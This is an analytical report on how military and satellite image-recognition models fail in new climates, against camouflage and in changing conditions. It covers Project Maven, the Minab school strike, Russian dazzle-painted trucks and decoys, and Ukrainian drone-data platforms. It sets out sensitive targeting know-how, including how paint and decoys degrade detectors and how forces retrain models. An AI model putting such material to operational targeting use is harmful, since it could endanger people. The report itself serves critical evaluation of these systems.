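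Government Executive's *The Pentagon's New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017) gave figures for Project Maven's first deployment and quoted Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan, the general in charge. Most later figures come from Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who published a history of the project in 2026. Kraus reviewed that book, and Manson gave further details in an interview with The Wire China. York's *NYT: Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields* (Kyiv Independent, 2024) gives a second-hand account of Bloomberg's 2024 comparison of soldiers and software.

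| Setting | Reported performance | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| First deployment, December 2017, after a few days | About 60% of objects correct | Press report with an official interview |
| Same deployment, after just over a week | About 80% correct | Press report with an official interview |
| Early use in Somalia | More than half of detections wrong | Journalist's book, as reviewed |
| Philippines | 30% or lower | Journalist's interview |
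| Ukraine, 2022, before retraining | 10% to 30% | Journalist's interview |
| Tanks, reported in 2024 | Soldiers 84%, software about 60%, software in snow 30% | Press report, second-hand |

Shanahan explained that the first deployment site had more scrub and fewer buildings than the training videos, as well as animals that hadn't appeared in some of the footage. The team updated the software six times in about eight days, while analysts corrected its mistakes. The rise in accuracy from 60% to 80% is evidence that the team could adapt the software to one place, but not of how the updated software would perform in the next. The first-day accuracy is unknown because the 60% figure comes from a few days into the trial.

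Manson's account of the first deployment is much less favorable. It places the deployment in Somalia, whereas Government Executive placed it at an undisclosed location in the Middle East. Allen wrote that military users strongly praised the software, but according to Kraus, Manson's book describes special operators who found it useless and disconnected it. They later found some uses for it with a contractor's help. During one raid, it detected a person hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed. Even then, more than half of its detections were wrong.

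That last figure and the official 80% could both be true, because "accuracy" can mean different things when software has to find objects as well as name them. Two standard measures are

recall = correct detections / objects present

precision = correct detections / all detections

Suppose a drone films 100 vehicles, and the software correctly marks 80 of them but also marks 100 bushes and animals as vehicles. Recall is 80%, but 100 of the 180 detections are wrong, so precision is 44%. Scrub and animals could cause this kind of error without making any vehicle harder to recognize. None of the public accounts specifies which measure its percentages refer to.

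Precision is especially easy to lose in satellite images. Vice Adm. Frank Whitworth, then director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), said in The Cipher Brief's *Leveraging AI in No-Fail Mission for U.S. Intelligence* that an object of interest typically fills about 0.02% of the view. An image contains about 5,000 patches of that size. A detector that wrongly marked one empty patch in 1,000 would produce about five false detections per image, and unfamiliar ground could easily raise that rate.

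### Snow, tanks and the comparison with soldiers

Soldiers appear to recognize tanks better than the software does, based on Bloomberg's 2024 figures, but the size of the difference is uncertain. It's unclear from York's summary whether soldiers and software saw the same images, or how well the soldiers did in snow, which may have hurt both. Manson also told The Wire China that the Maven team struggled to judge its algorithms partly because it had no baseline for human performance, which makes it harder to tell where the 84% came from.

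The 60% average also depends on the mix of images. If a third of the test images had shown snow, and the software had scored 30% on those and 75% on the rest, the average would have been 60%. Without the snow images, the same software would have averaged 75%. An army would need the separate figures to know what to expect in summer and in winter.

In Manson's account, several things changed at once in each new theater. The Philippines had green backgrounds and different objects. In Ukraine, the software failed to recognize tanks or objects in snow, and it couldn't distinguish tanks whose turrets had been blown off, which made it useless for assessing battle damage. Snow is a new setting, a vehicle type missing from training is an unfamiliar object, and a destroyed tank is a known object in a new state. The reports support the conclusion that performance collapsed, but they can't show how much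 each change contributed.

To restore detection performance in Ukraine, US forces redirected satellites to collect images of the Russian column on the road to Kyiv, and contractors retrained the algorithms on the new data. In Bateman and Manson (2026), *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, Manson describes calls to companies including Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business for better algorithms overnight. Detection scores began to recover, though Manson gives no final figure. A network trained on tanks photographed on the same road in the same weeks could learn to associate tanks with that road. No public account addresses whether this happened.

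By May 2022 the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps was regularly using Maven to pass possible targets to Ukraine, as many as 267 on one day, according to Kraus. This is good evidence that the system was useful when people checked its output. The count doesn't measure accuracy, because it leaves out the false detections that analysts rejected and the vehicles that nobody found.

According to public accounts, people rather than software noticed the problems. Members of the corps interviewed for *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) recalled an algorithm getting worse as the weather changed. It still worked, but the soldiers knew it could do better and went to the developers, who improved it across different weather conditions. The corps tested and updated the wider system in 90-day cycles tied to military exercises. This approach depends on users who know what good performance looks like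 and can check the output against another source. A unit in its first week in an unfamiliar country may lack both that knowledge and a way to check.

### Newer figures are mostly about speed

NGA took over Maven's image-recognition work in 2023, and the figures it has published since then mostly describe the system's speed. In May 2025, *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium* (Whitworth, 2025) reported that delays in processing images had fallen by 80% in a year, and called processing speed the best measure of the year's progress. NGA's web page *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* lists models that "meet or exceed human detection" among the objectives Maven has helped with, but gives no scores.

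Manson's 2026 interviews are less encouraging. The military began a large effort in 2023 to collect images of Chinese vessels, and later showed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff an algorithm that could recognize a Chinese destroyer. Manson told The Wire China that accuracy was still lower than anyone would want. On a drone boat with one camera, a drop of sea spray on the lens could interrupt tracking. Manson told Bateman that automatic target recognition had not succeeded on the drones covered in the book. Part of the reason was late delivery and the difficulty of installing software on many types of drone, so changed conditions don't fully explain the failure.

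Speed affects how well people can catch the software's errors. Whitworth and Probasco both report that a targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven matched the efficiency of a cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. Army leaders want units to make 1,000 decisions an hour about whether to select or dismiss a target. If 20 people shared those decisions equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision. That may be enough to confirm a clear tank on familiar ground, but it leaves little time to consider whether the software still works in new terrain. One officer in Manson's book described a rapid rhythm of "Accept. Accept. Accept" when approving the software's suggestions.

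### Adding information about the local environment

One alternative to retraining a recognizer for a new climate is to give it information about local conditions along with the image. Researchers have tried this with thermal images of buried and surface objects from New Hampshire, Mississippi, Arizona and Panama. Buried objects are hard to recognize in thermal images because they usually show up only as a slight difference in ground temperature, which depends on sunshine, soil and moisture. The same object can look warm at one hour and disappear at another.

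An autoencoder, a network trained to compress its input and then reconstruct it, first reduces data about the environment to a short list of numbers, which it can do even when some measurements are missing. The recognizer then combines that list with the thermal image. To test transfer, the researchers leave a whole climate out of training. They can then compare, for example, how well the system works in a wet tropical climate after training in a similar subtropical one or only in dissimilar ones. They also test whether adding artificial images, generated from a physical model, helps in the omitted climate.

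Leaving out a whole climate is a much better test than a random split, but four sites are few examples for learning how climate changes an image. The environmental data could also become a shortcut. If one site had more buried objects than another, a network could use the weather readings to identify the site and predict buried objects more often there, as the pneumonia classifier did with hospitals. And in a climate unlike any in training, the environmental readings are also out-of-distribution, so the recognizer has not been trained to interpret them.

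### Official testing for new regions

US rules require some testing outside familiar conditions. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) covers operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, including weapons under Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomy in weapons. The manual lets developers see an ordinary test set, which may come from the same population as the training data. It also calls for an independent test set that developers never see. That set must combine familiar and out-of-distribution examples to show how the system performs as operational and environmental conditions change. Testing has to continue after the system enters service, and the independent set should grow over time.

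This comes close to requiring tests on held-out places and dates, which would expose a shift, but it leaves important choices to the testers. The independent set must share no "common instance" with the others, which rules out identical images but, read literally, allows neighboring frames from the same flight. Such frames caused much of the trouble in the radar tests. The provision on test data also doesn't specify which regions to include, so a system could pass with examples from snow without any evidence that it works in jungle. *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, from the department's own testing office, describes comprehensive testing as challenging for many AI components and the necessary tools as still emerging.

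NGA has a separate program to accredit image-recognition models. According to NGA (2024), accreditation evaluates how a program develops and tests its models. Whitworth reported that the agency had accredited two by May 2025. Accreditation alone doesn't establish that a model is accurate in a region where nobody has tested it.

The agency has also responded by building more models. In GovCIO Media's *NGA Eyes Multimodal AI in Next Phase of Geospatial Analysis*, Whitworth said that Maven uses many models because the agency can tailor them to different situations. In the 2025 speech, he also described a tool that lets troops create a new model in the field in hours or days instead of months. Tailored models should do better in the conditions they were built for, but someone has to choose the right one and notice when it no longer fits, as may happen after an overnight snowfall.

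Fast updates also conflict with careful testing. A retrained model can make errors that the old one didn't, so the old model's test results no longer fully apply. Pierson, however, worries that approval processes freeze models while conditions change, and that classification rules keep developers from the images they need for retraining. Maven's six updates in eight days would have been impossible under a months-long approval process, but the public accounts don't describe any independent test of each update. A reasonable compromise would be to set aside labeled images from the new region, keep them from the developers, and test every update on them before use. Once the images existed, each test would take hours.

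Some officials and vendors are more optimistic about transfer. NGA's *AI Revolutionizes Mapping Updates and Accuracy* quotes an executive at Impact Observatory, a mapping company, who reported consistent results even when a model trained on one area was applied to a completely different one. This is a vendor's remark about land-cover maps, where the classes are broad and nothing is deliberately hidden, so it is weak evidence of whether software can find a camouflaged vehicle in a new country.

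### The strike on a school in Minab

Even a test in the right region can't catch every change, because a place's use can change while its appearance stays the same. During the US-Israeli war on Iran that began in February 2026, a strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) described press accounts in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026) reported that Palantir, which makes the Maven Smart System, says there is no evidence its software was at fault.

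These press reports and the company's statement do not establish that an image classifier mistook the school for something else. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that the Maven Smart System is a platform that combines many sources of data and helps people plan strikes. Image recognition is only one of those sources. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarizes a Los Angeles Times investigation that points instead to aging target databases and a missed note that identified one of the targets as a school.

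Outdated records can hide a concept shift. Suppose a barracks becomes a school, but its walls, roof and courtyard stay the same. A recognizer trained to label it a barracks would still do so, probably with high confidence. A detector of unfamiliar images would not flag the image, because it is familiar. More training images of barracks would not help either.

The missing information has to come from a recent source outside the image. The Los Angeles Times reported that some targeting experts want systems to compare targets automatically with public services such as Google Maps and send any conflict to a person for review. This check would catch only changes that the public map had recorded. A system could also track when someone last confirmed a building's use, and not treat an old record as current just because the latest image matches it.

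## Camouflage, decoys and retraining in the Ukraine war

In 2026, crews began painting Russian military trucks in occupied Ukraine with high-contrast stripes. The trucks did the same work as before, but they no longer looked like the trucks in existing training images.

### Striped trucks

Photographs of Russian trucks in "dazzle" paint appeared on social media in the last days of May 2026. In *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, Newdick (2026) identified two makes of heavy truck, Ural and KAMAZ, and two patterns, one of fairly straight zebra stripes and one of swirling, leaf-like shapes. The paint covered most outer surfaces, including the wheels. The term "dazzle" comes from the First World War, when the British navy painted ships in bold geometric shapes so that submarine crews would misjudge their course and range.

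The news organization RFE/RL reported that Ukraine had recently stepped up its drone attacks on Russian supply vehicles up to 200 km behind the front. One of Ukraine's drones, the US-made Hornet, reportedly costs $6,000. An operator selects an object, which AI may have flagged, and the drone flies into it without further steering. One person could therefore oversee several drones. A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian defense innovation program, told RFE/RL that a human always authorizes the strike.

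Paint probably matters most before the operator selects a target. The recognizer has to match the truck to what it learned before the mission, whereas the tracker stores the target's appearance, including any stripes, at the moment of selection and follows it from there. Newdick likewise presumes that the paint is meant to defeat the search rather than the final approach. If the software fails to flag a striped truck, an operator with several video feeds may never look at it.

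Geert De Cubber, a specialist in autonomous systems at Belgium's military academy, told RFE/RL that a recognition algorithm learns for itself which colors, patterns and textures go with each label. In Ukraine, the obvious cues would include forest-green paint and the letter Z that Russian forces put on their vehicles, both of which are shortcuts that can be painted over. De Cubber said that stripes that were not in the training data "would certainly have an effect" on the detector.

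Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, said the paint pushes vehicles "out of distribution". A person can easily see through the disguise, but Humphreys expects the classifier to need retraining on thousands of images of painted vehicles. The Russians could then change the pattern, so each paint job would work only briefly. Brave1's spokesman said Russian forces were continuously testing new camouflage and Ukraine was continuously adapting, but declined to give specifics.

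No public measurement shows how well the paint works. De Cubber and Humphreys were reasoning from how classifiers learn, and neither cited a test. *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), a web page from Humphreys' group, the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory, repeats the comments to RFE/RL and reports no experimental result. A test would compare how often the software flags striped and plain trucks when viewed from the same drone, at the same distance and in the same light.

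Newdick gives several reasons why the effect could be small. Infrared cameras may not be affected, especially at longer wavelengths. The stripes also make a truck much easier for people to spot, and developers could train drones to look for the stripes.

### Tires on parked aircraft

Russia had tried something similar with aircraft. From about August 2023, satellite images showed old tires on the wings and bodies of parked bombers. The War Zone suggested that the tires were meant to confuse missiles and drones that compare their camera's view with a stored image of the target.

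In September 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, which runs American military operations in the Middle East, called the tires a "classic unclassified example" and said that when they are on a plane's wings, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". Newdick treats this as confirmation of what the tires were for. Her remarks are good evidence that a senior official took the problem seriously, but Moore did not name a model or give an error rate. A missile that matches images also works differently from a classifier, so the tires could defeat one and not the other.

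### Claims that software sees through decoys

Paint is supposed to make software miss a real vehicle, whereas a decoy makes it report one that isn't there. RFE/RL notes that Russia has painted outlines of aircraft and submarines on its bases to draw missiles onto empty concrete. UNITED24 Media's *How this 100-year-old war trick is outsmarting Russian drones in Ukraine* mentions inflatable fighter jets and fake T-72 tanks as other decoys.

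*How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (Euromaidan Press, 2026) reports the Ukrainian defense ministry's claim that its system can tell real equipment from decoys by geometry, surface texture and heat, but gives no error rate. Combining several cues makes sense, because a decoy has to imitate all of them. But UNITED24 Media reports that many decoys contain heat sources and look much like real vehicles to a thermal sensor, so heat may not be a reliable cue.

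*Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the think tank CSIS that draws on dozens of interviews with officials and manufacturers, lists among its key findings that AI software counters decoys and camouflage that can fool the human eye. But a later chapter describes decoys and camouflage as one of the most pressing problems for target recognition, because they confuse both algorithms and people. The study also says that the systems then on the battlefield were limited to basic recognition and tracking, so the key finding seems closer to what developers hope for than to a proven ability.

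Claims about simpler abilities, such as recognition range, also conflict. CSIS gives an average recognition range of 1 km in combat. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) cites a Ukrainian manufacturer who said in May 2025 that the cameras on small attack drones could not recognize targets at 500 meters. The two claims may refer to different products, so a figure for one company's drone may not hold for another's.

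The most specific official figure comes from the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*. It states that an automated system processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month and detects 70% of all enemy targets in real time. This sounds like recall, the share of real targets that the software finds, but the ministry does not explain how it counted "all" targets. Suppose analysts found 100 vehicles in a set of videos and the software found 70 of them. If another 40 were so well hidden that both missed them, true recall would be 50%. Good camouflage can therefore lower true recall without changing the reported figure. The figure also doesn't show how many of the system's detections were decoys.

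Other software leaves the judgment to people. A program called Clarity marks suspicious objects in photographs from reconnaissance flights, each of which produces 1,500 to 2,000 images. Its developer says in Mezha's *Ukraine has developed artificial intelligence to detect disguised Russian positions* that it cuts processing time from up to six hours to 20 or 30 minutes. That claim concerns speed, but the design makes sense for dealing with decoys because an analyst still examines what the software marks.

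### The cycle of repainting and retraining

Humphreys' description implies a cycle with six steps:

1. **The opponent changes the vehicles' appearance.** Paint is cheap and needs no knowledge of the software.
2. **Errors rise.** The other side may not notice at once, because a truck that the software misses leaves no record. Someone has to see it in the video or find a photograph online.
3. **Drones collect images of the new appearance.** Ukraine has over 9,000 drones in the air, according to Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day*, but a new pattern is rare at first. A minute of video at 30 frames a second contains 1,800 images, all of them near-duplicates if they show one truck.
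4. **People label the images.** A developer for Ukraine's National Guard, who goes by "Walrus", told Euromaidan Press that cleaning and labeling data is, along with training, the most expensive and time-consuming part of the work.
5. **Developers retrain the model, test it and send it to the drones.** CSIS reports that Ukrainian companies prefer small models, partly because they can update them quickly.
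6. **The opponent changes the appearance again.**

RFE/RL suggests that the sixth step may already have begun, since the swirling pattern appeared after the zebra stripes. But Newdick's June 1 article shows both patterns among the first photographs, so different crews may have painted their trucks differently.

The outcome depends on how long each side takes. Let T be the time between changes of appearance and R the time the other side needs to update its model. If accuracy is A₀ on the new appearance before retraining and A₁ afterwards, average accuracy over a full cycle is

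A₁ − (R/T)(A₁ − A₀), when R is no longer than T.

Suppose accuracy is 80% when the model is up to date (A₁) and 40% when it is out of date (A₀), and the paint changes every six weeks. If an update takes one week, average accuracy is 73%. If it takes three weeks, the average falls to 60%. If it takes six weeks or more, the model is always out of date and accuracy stays at 40%. The formula is only a rough guide because it assumes that all the trucks change at once and that retraining works every time.

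Few public figures exist for either period. CSIS describes a Ukrainian network of microphones that identifies drones and missiles by sound. When a new type of drone appears, the team needs about a week to collect enough recordings, then updates every station remotely. Project Maven was faster, with six updates in about eight days. C-UAS Hub's *UK and Ukraine strike three-year drone technology pact* reports that drone designs change about every six weeks. None of these figures is about paint, but they suggest that a well-organized army could often retrain before the next change.

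The Russians' speed depends partly on how quickly they can tell whether a pattern works. Suppose 20 striped trucks and 20 plain ones drive the same road, and drones destroy two striped trucks and four plain ones. This is only weak evidence that the stripes help. If the paint made no difference and drones destroyed six of the 40 trucks at random, two or fewer would be striped about a third of the time. Commanders would need to see many more losses to be sure, and until then they may keep a useless pattern or drop a good one.

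### Why camouflage is harder to prepare for than a season

An opponent can look for the changes that cause the recognizer the most errors and make new changes after the model improves, whereas snow returns in much the same form each year, whatever the model's weak points are.

Suppose a developer tests a recognizer on trucks in five paint patterns, and it finds 80%, 75%, 70%, 60% and 30% of the trucks in each pattern, respectively, an average of 63%. If crews notice that trucks with the fifth pattern survive most often, they will use it on every truck, and the recognizer will find 30%. Retraining on the fifth pattern fixes that weakness, but the crews can look for another. Even a system that declined to label striped trucks would help the opponent if no one were free to check them.

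The opponent may not keep this advantage. Old patterns stay in the training set, so reusing one should gain the opponent little. A model trained on many patterns might also learn to ignore paint and rely on shape. Newdick notes that developers can train models quickly in simulated environments, but considers it unclear how hard it would be to cope with an endless supply of patterns. Newdick also cites Moore's concern that programmers could spend a lot of time for little gain.

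A developer could test how well a model handles new camouflage by leaving a whole pattern out of training and testing on it. If accuracy on unseen patterns rises as the developer adds other patterns to training, each new pattern will reduce accuracy less. Ukraine has part of what this test requires. CSIS reports that Avengers, a team within the defense ministry, keeps a separate validation set. For a given tank, the set includes color variations and images of the tank camouflaged, hidden in bushes or under an anti-drone net. The public accounts include no scores on this set.

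### Military buses and school buses

A recognizer has to generalize to identify a vehicle despite its paint, but De Cubber warned against too much generalization. "If you train the algorithm on military buses," he told RFE/RL, "you wouldn't want it to generalize the detection to school buses." In his view, the list of things a military system may target has to stay tightly constrained.

The same cue can be a shortcut for one purpose and essential for another. A model should ignore color to recognize a KAMAZ truck under any paint. But civilian firms also drive KAMAZ trucks, and green paint or a military marking may be the only visible sign that a truck belongs to the army. A model that ignores paint will treat army and civilian trucks as the same. This is a practical danger in Ukraine, where RFE/RL reports that the drones attack trucks on roads that military and civilian vehicles share.

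An invented example shows the cost. A road carries 1,000 trucks of one make, 100 military and 900 civilian.

| Model | Military trucks flagged | Civilian trucks flagged | Share of flagged trucks that are military |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, relies on markings and color | 60 | 9 | 87% |
| Broad, relies on shape | 90 | 90 | 50% |

The broad model finds 50% more military trucks, but it also flags ten times as many civilian trucks. A commander who looked only at the first column would miss the increase in flagged civilian trucks and choose the broad model.

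Including civilian vehicles in the training data helps a model learn to distinguish them from military ones. CSIS describes one Ukrainian product whose labels include civilian cars and minivans. However, how well the model makes this distinction depends on its training examples, and civilian vehicles differ from country to country.

Newdick's suggestion that drones could hunt for the stripes has a similar weakness. Newdick reasons that a striped truck would be hostile by default because nothing else on the battlefield looks like one. That may be true for now, but a model trained to look for stripes has learned a new shortcut, and it would also flag a striped decoy or a civilian truck with similar paint. Software could safely use stripes to prompt a person to look more closely, but not as proof that a truck is military.

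### Combat data for other countries' developers

On March 12, 2026, Ukraine's defense minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced a platform on which allies could train drone software using Ukrainian battlefield data. He said the data included millions of annotated images from tens of thousands of combat flights (Reuters, *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models*, 2026). *Ukraine is now the world's AI war lab* (Ritters, 2026) reports more than two million hours of footage, with over five terabytes added every day.

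The Ukrainian ministry says the platform, Avengers Labs, is built around 5 million labeled frames. At 30 frames a second, two million hours of video contain about 216 billion frames, or 43,000 for every labeled one. Labeling therefore limits the training set far more than filming does. The labeled frames are also not independent examples. If they came from tens of thousands of flights, each flight supplied about 50 to 500 of them on average, often of the same vehicles.

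The terms are stricter than Ritters' phrase "direct access" suggests. Applicants must have no owners or managers with ties to Russia, no businesses there and no sanctions against them. Britain became the first foreign country with access to the platform. The UK Prime Minister's Office (2026), in *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning technology*, announced the agreement on August 24 and promised help from British universities and companies in return. Of the first pilot projects, one uses buried fiber-optic cables as sensors and the other develops low-power chips, so neither tests vehicle recognition in a new place.

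A month later Britain invited up to a dozen companies to propose uses for the platform. Livingstone (2026), in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*, reports that Ukraine anonymizes the data and releases it after a delay to protect its soldiers. British developers work inside a secure perimeter and cannot download the dataset.

The delay adds directly to R in the cycle described above, and its length isn't public. A British company could be training on last month's paint schemes while Ukrainian developers work on this week's. Deborah Fairlamb, an investor in Ukrainian defense companies, told Euromaidan Press that Ukraine's advantage comes from constant updating. A model trained once on this data and never updated would lose much of that advantage.

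American developers gained another source in June 2026, when Enabled Intelligence, a Virginia company that labels images for the US government, offered more than 500,000 hours of labeled drone footage from Ukraine to approved users in the United States, Ukraine and NATO countries. Its chief executive, Peter Kant, told DefenseScoop that the footage covers "every weather condition, every terrain type" (*Data from ‘half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage’*, 2026). This is a seller's claim, and it can't be literally true, since Ukraine has no jungle. Kant did not disclose where the footage came from, so outsiders cannot check which regions and months it covers.

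### What Ukrainian footage can teach elsewhere

Combat footage shows things that test ranges rarely provide, such as Russian vehicles with improvised armor, nets and battle damage, filmed by cheap drones in poor light. Much of this footage should be useful wherever the same vehicles and cameras appear. It would probably help most in another war with Russia in a similar landscape.

Drone footage from Ukraine lacks images of terrain, vehicles and camouflage found only in other theaters. The mix of vehicles will also differ, so a model trained on that footage could raise far more false alarms in a country where most traffic is civilian. Project Maven's early models, trained on Middle Eastern footage, did badly in Ukraine.

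Ukrainian developers found that their data could go out of date within one country. CSIS recounts that in 2022 the Avengers team trained models to follow Russian columns, using footage from fixed cameras along major roads. Those models became less useful when Russian forces left the north and vehicles stopped moving freely. The team had to start again with drone footage, which varied much more in viewpoint, resolution and object size. It later found that several small models, each for a particular kind of footage, were more accurate than one general model. "Jack", another developer for the National Guard, similarly told Euromaidan Press that thermal tracking at night and optical tracking by day are separate problems, and that each needs its own training and evaluation.

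The data could still be very useful for measuring how well models transfer. The Avengers labeling rules cover season and image resolution, so a developer could train on summer footage and test on winter footage, or hold out footage from one type of drone for testing. Where the records include location, the developer could train on open southern farmland and test on northern forests. A model that failed in the forests would be a poor candidate for a different continent. Success there would be weaker evidence that the model transfers, because the vehicles, drones and opponent would be the same as in training.

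## Satellite models across climates, continents and seasons

Ukrainian developers could hold out a season or a region from training to test how well their models transfer. Researchers in civilian satellite mapping already do this and publish their images and scores. Nobody is trying to hide the fields or flooded houses they map, so the drops in score below come from natural shifts alone.

### Object detectors in a new climate

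*Benchmarking Object Detectors under Real-World Distribution Shifts in Satellite Imagery* (Al-Emadi, Yang and Ofli, 2025) introduces three image collections called RWDS (Real-World Distribution Shifts). One of them sorts 30 cm resolution satellite images into tropical, arid and temperate climate zones. It covers the 16 object classes that appear at least 30 times in every zone. The team trained six detectors on each zone separately and tested each trained detector in all three zones.

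A detector has to locate an object correctly as well as classify it. The usual measure of location accuracy is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the predicted and true boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. A predicted box of the right size that is shifted sideways by a quarter of its width has an IoU of 0.75/1.25, or 0.6.

Average precision summarizes how well a detector finds one class. It takes the detections in order of confidence and averages the precision at each point where the detector finds another real object. If an image contains two buildings, and the first and third boxes are correct, precision is 1/1 at the first building and 2/3 at the second, which gives an average precision of 0.83. Mean average precision (mAP) is the average over all classes. RWDS also averages over ten IoU thresholds, from 0.50 to 0.95, and reports scores from 0 to 100. The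 box with an IoU of 0.6 would pass only three of the ten thresholds, so scores tend to be low.

To measure the cost of a move, Al-Emadi and colleagues calculate the performance drop:

PD = 100 × (mAP_home − mAP_away) / mAP_home

Both scores come from the same test images. The home score is for a detector trained in the zone where those images were taken, and the away score is the average for detectors trained in other zones. On tropical scenes, Grounding DINO, a detector built on a foundation model, scored 12.9 after training on tropical scenes, 6.9 after training on arid scenes and 8.1 after training on temperate ones. Its away score is therefore 7.5, and the performance drop is 100 × (12.9 − 7.5)/12.9, or 42%. If an IoU of 0.5 is enough to count a detection as correct, the home and away scores rise to 27.9 and 17.0, but the drop is still 39%.

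The home scores may be slightly too high, because the procedure for splitting each zone into training and test images balances the number of objects per class but doesn't keep neighboring images of one city in the same set.

### Why arid scenes show smaller drops

Arid scenes seem to be the exception. Grounding DINO's score dropped only 7% there, compared with 46% in temperate scenes. Scores in the benchmark's supplement suggest the drop was small mostly because the home score was weak.

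| Test scenes | Trained in the same zone | Trained in one other zone | Trained in both other zones | Trained in all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tropical | 12.9 | 6.9 (arid), 8.1 (temperate) | 8.8 | 13.5 |
| Arid | 10.8 | 8.6 (tropical), 11.4 (temperate) | 11.0 | 13.8 |
| Temperate | 13.1 | 7.2 (tropical), 6.9 (arid) | 9.3 | 12.9 |

The arid training set has about 43,000 objects, roughly a third as many as either of the others. Grounding DINO did better on arid scenes after training on temperate images than after training on arid ones. With training images from all three zones, it scored 13.8 on arid scenes, its highest score anywhere, so arid scenes are not especially hard. If the score from training on all three zones replaces the home score in the formula, the drop is 28% for arid scenes, 44% for tropical scenes and 45% for temperate ones. Moving to arid scenes is still easier, but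 by much less than the published drops suggest.

A small performance drop can therefore mean either that a detector transfers well or that the local detector was poor. A developer comparing systems should look at each system's score in the new location rather than the drop.

### Training in several regions

Training on two zones instead of one raised Grounding DINO's average away score from 7.5 to 8.8 on tropical scenes, from 10.0 to 11.0 on arid scenes and from 7.1 to 9.3 on temperate scenes. But its performance drop on arid scenes grew from 7% to 12%, because the extra training data improved the home score even more.

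Al-Emadi and colleagues conclude that multi-source training improves transfer. But they compare it with the average of the single-zone detectors, which includes poorly matched ones. On arid scenes, the detector trained only on temperate images scored 11.4, slightly better than the one trained on both temperate and tropical images. Two zones also provide more training images than one, so any improvement could have come from the number of images rather than their variety. In Shaya's radar tests, which kept the number of images fixed, adding viewing angles did not help. Still, a developer can't know in advance which single region will resemble the next one, so training on several is the safer choice.

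The other two RWDS collections concern disasters, and the detector has to find buildings and classify each as damaged or undamaged. After training on floods in the United States, Grounding DINO scored 31.3 on other American images and 3.3 on Indian ones, which is 89% lower. Most of that difference comes from the Indian images or labels being harder, because a version trained on Indian floods scored only 6.7 on Indian images. Measured against that 6.7, the performance drop is 51%. In the other direction, the version trained in India scored 10.8 on American images, a drop of 65% from the 31.3 scored by the version trained on American floods.

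Moving models between four North American hurricanes was no easier, with scores dropping by 56% to 75%. Class frequencies change between storms as well as appearance. Damaged buildings make up 82% of the training examples for Hurricane Matthew and 21% for Hurricane Florence. Training on the other three storms together raised the score on Florence to 28.2, compared with an average of 17.4 and a best of 23.7 from training on a single storm. On Hurricane Harvey, the same approach scored only 9.4, below the best single-storm result (10.2) and far below the 31.0 from training on Harvey itself.

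### A better starting model and ordinary training

*Analysing Satellite Imagery Classification under Spatial Domain Shift across Geographic Regions* (2025) compares training methods for domain generalization, the problem of performing well in places that the training data don't cover. The comparison uses DSGR (Domain Shift across Geographic Regions), a large new dataset for classifying satellite images from different parts of the world. Some regions, such as Africa and Oceania, have few labeled images.

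The recent methods all performed about equally, and poorly. Al-Emadi and colleagues surpassed even the leading specialized methods by combining ordinary training, which minimizes the average error on the training images, with CLIP, a foundation model trained on pictures and their captions. In detection, the two models built on foundation models, Grounding DINO and GLIP, also had smaller drops in performance than the other four in every climate zone. A developer with limited time would probably gain more from a better starting model than from a more elaborate training method.

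Choosing that model is harder. *EarthShift* (Doerksen and Kerner, 2026) found no model that was best under every type of shift. Among models retrained in full for each task, the top three each ranked first on at least one type of shift, but none on more than two. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) ranked 16 image models on clean satellite images and again after adding simulated degradation such as cloud. The more severe the degradation, the less the clean ranking predicted the new one. As with the radar networks, the best score on familiar data was a poor guide to which model to use elsewhere.

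### One crop model in 12 countries

In the satellite tests so far, researchers trained a new model for each comparison, but someone who downloads a finished model wants to know how it will behave in a new country. Prithvi-EO-2.0 is a foundation model with 600 million parameters that NASA and IBM pretrained on a worldwide archive of satellite images. Its developers also released a crop-mapping version, trained further on about 5,000 labeled samples from the United States. This version takes images of one place on three dates, in six visible and infrared bands, and assigns each 30-meter pixel to one of 13 classes, such as corn, soybeans, cotton, forest or open water.

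In *Transferability and operational reliability of a Prithvi crop classification foundation model*, Kolluru, Shinde and colleagues (2026) ran the released crop model unchanged on 37 "events" in 12 countries, each event being one place imaged on three dates. None of the events, not even the 12 in the United States, matched the training data in region, cropping system and season together. The team measured the share of pixels on which the model's output agreed with an existing crop map of each region.

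Average accuracy was 65% in the United States, 55% in South America, 46% in Canada and 40% in Europe. Accuracy also varied widely within each region. In the United States, it ranged from 84% at Kearney, Nebraska, to 46% or less at two sites in Texas, where users couldn't have relied on the national average. That range is wider than the gap between the US and European averages.

The ranking of the regions depends on the measure. Macro-F1 combines precision and recall for each class, then weights all classes equally, however rare. Canada came last on macro-F1, at 0.16, and Europe scored 0.25. A few types of land cover dominate the Canadian scenes, so a model can match the map on most pixels while missing nearly all the minor crops. For example, a model that labeled every pixel "forest" in a scene that is 80% forest would be 80% accurate.

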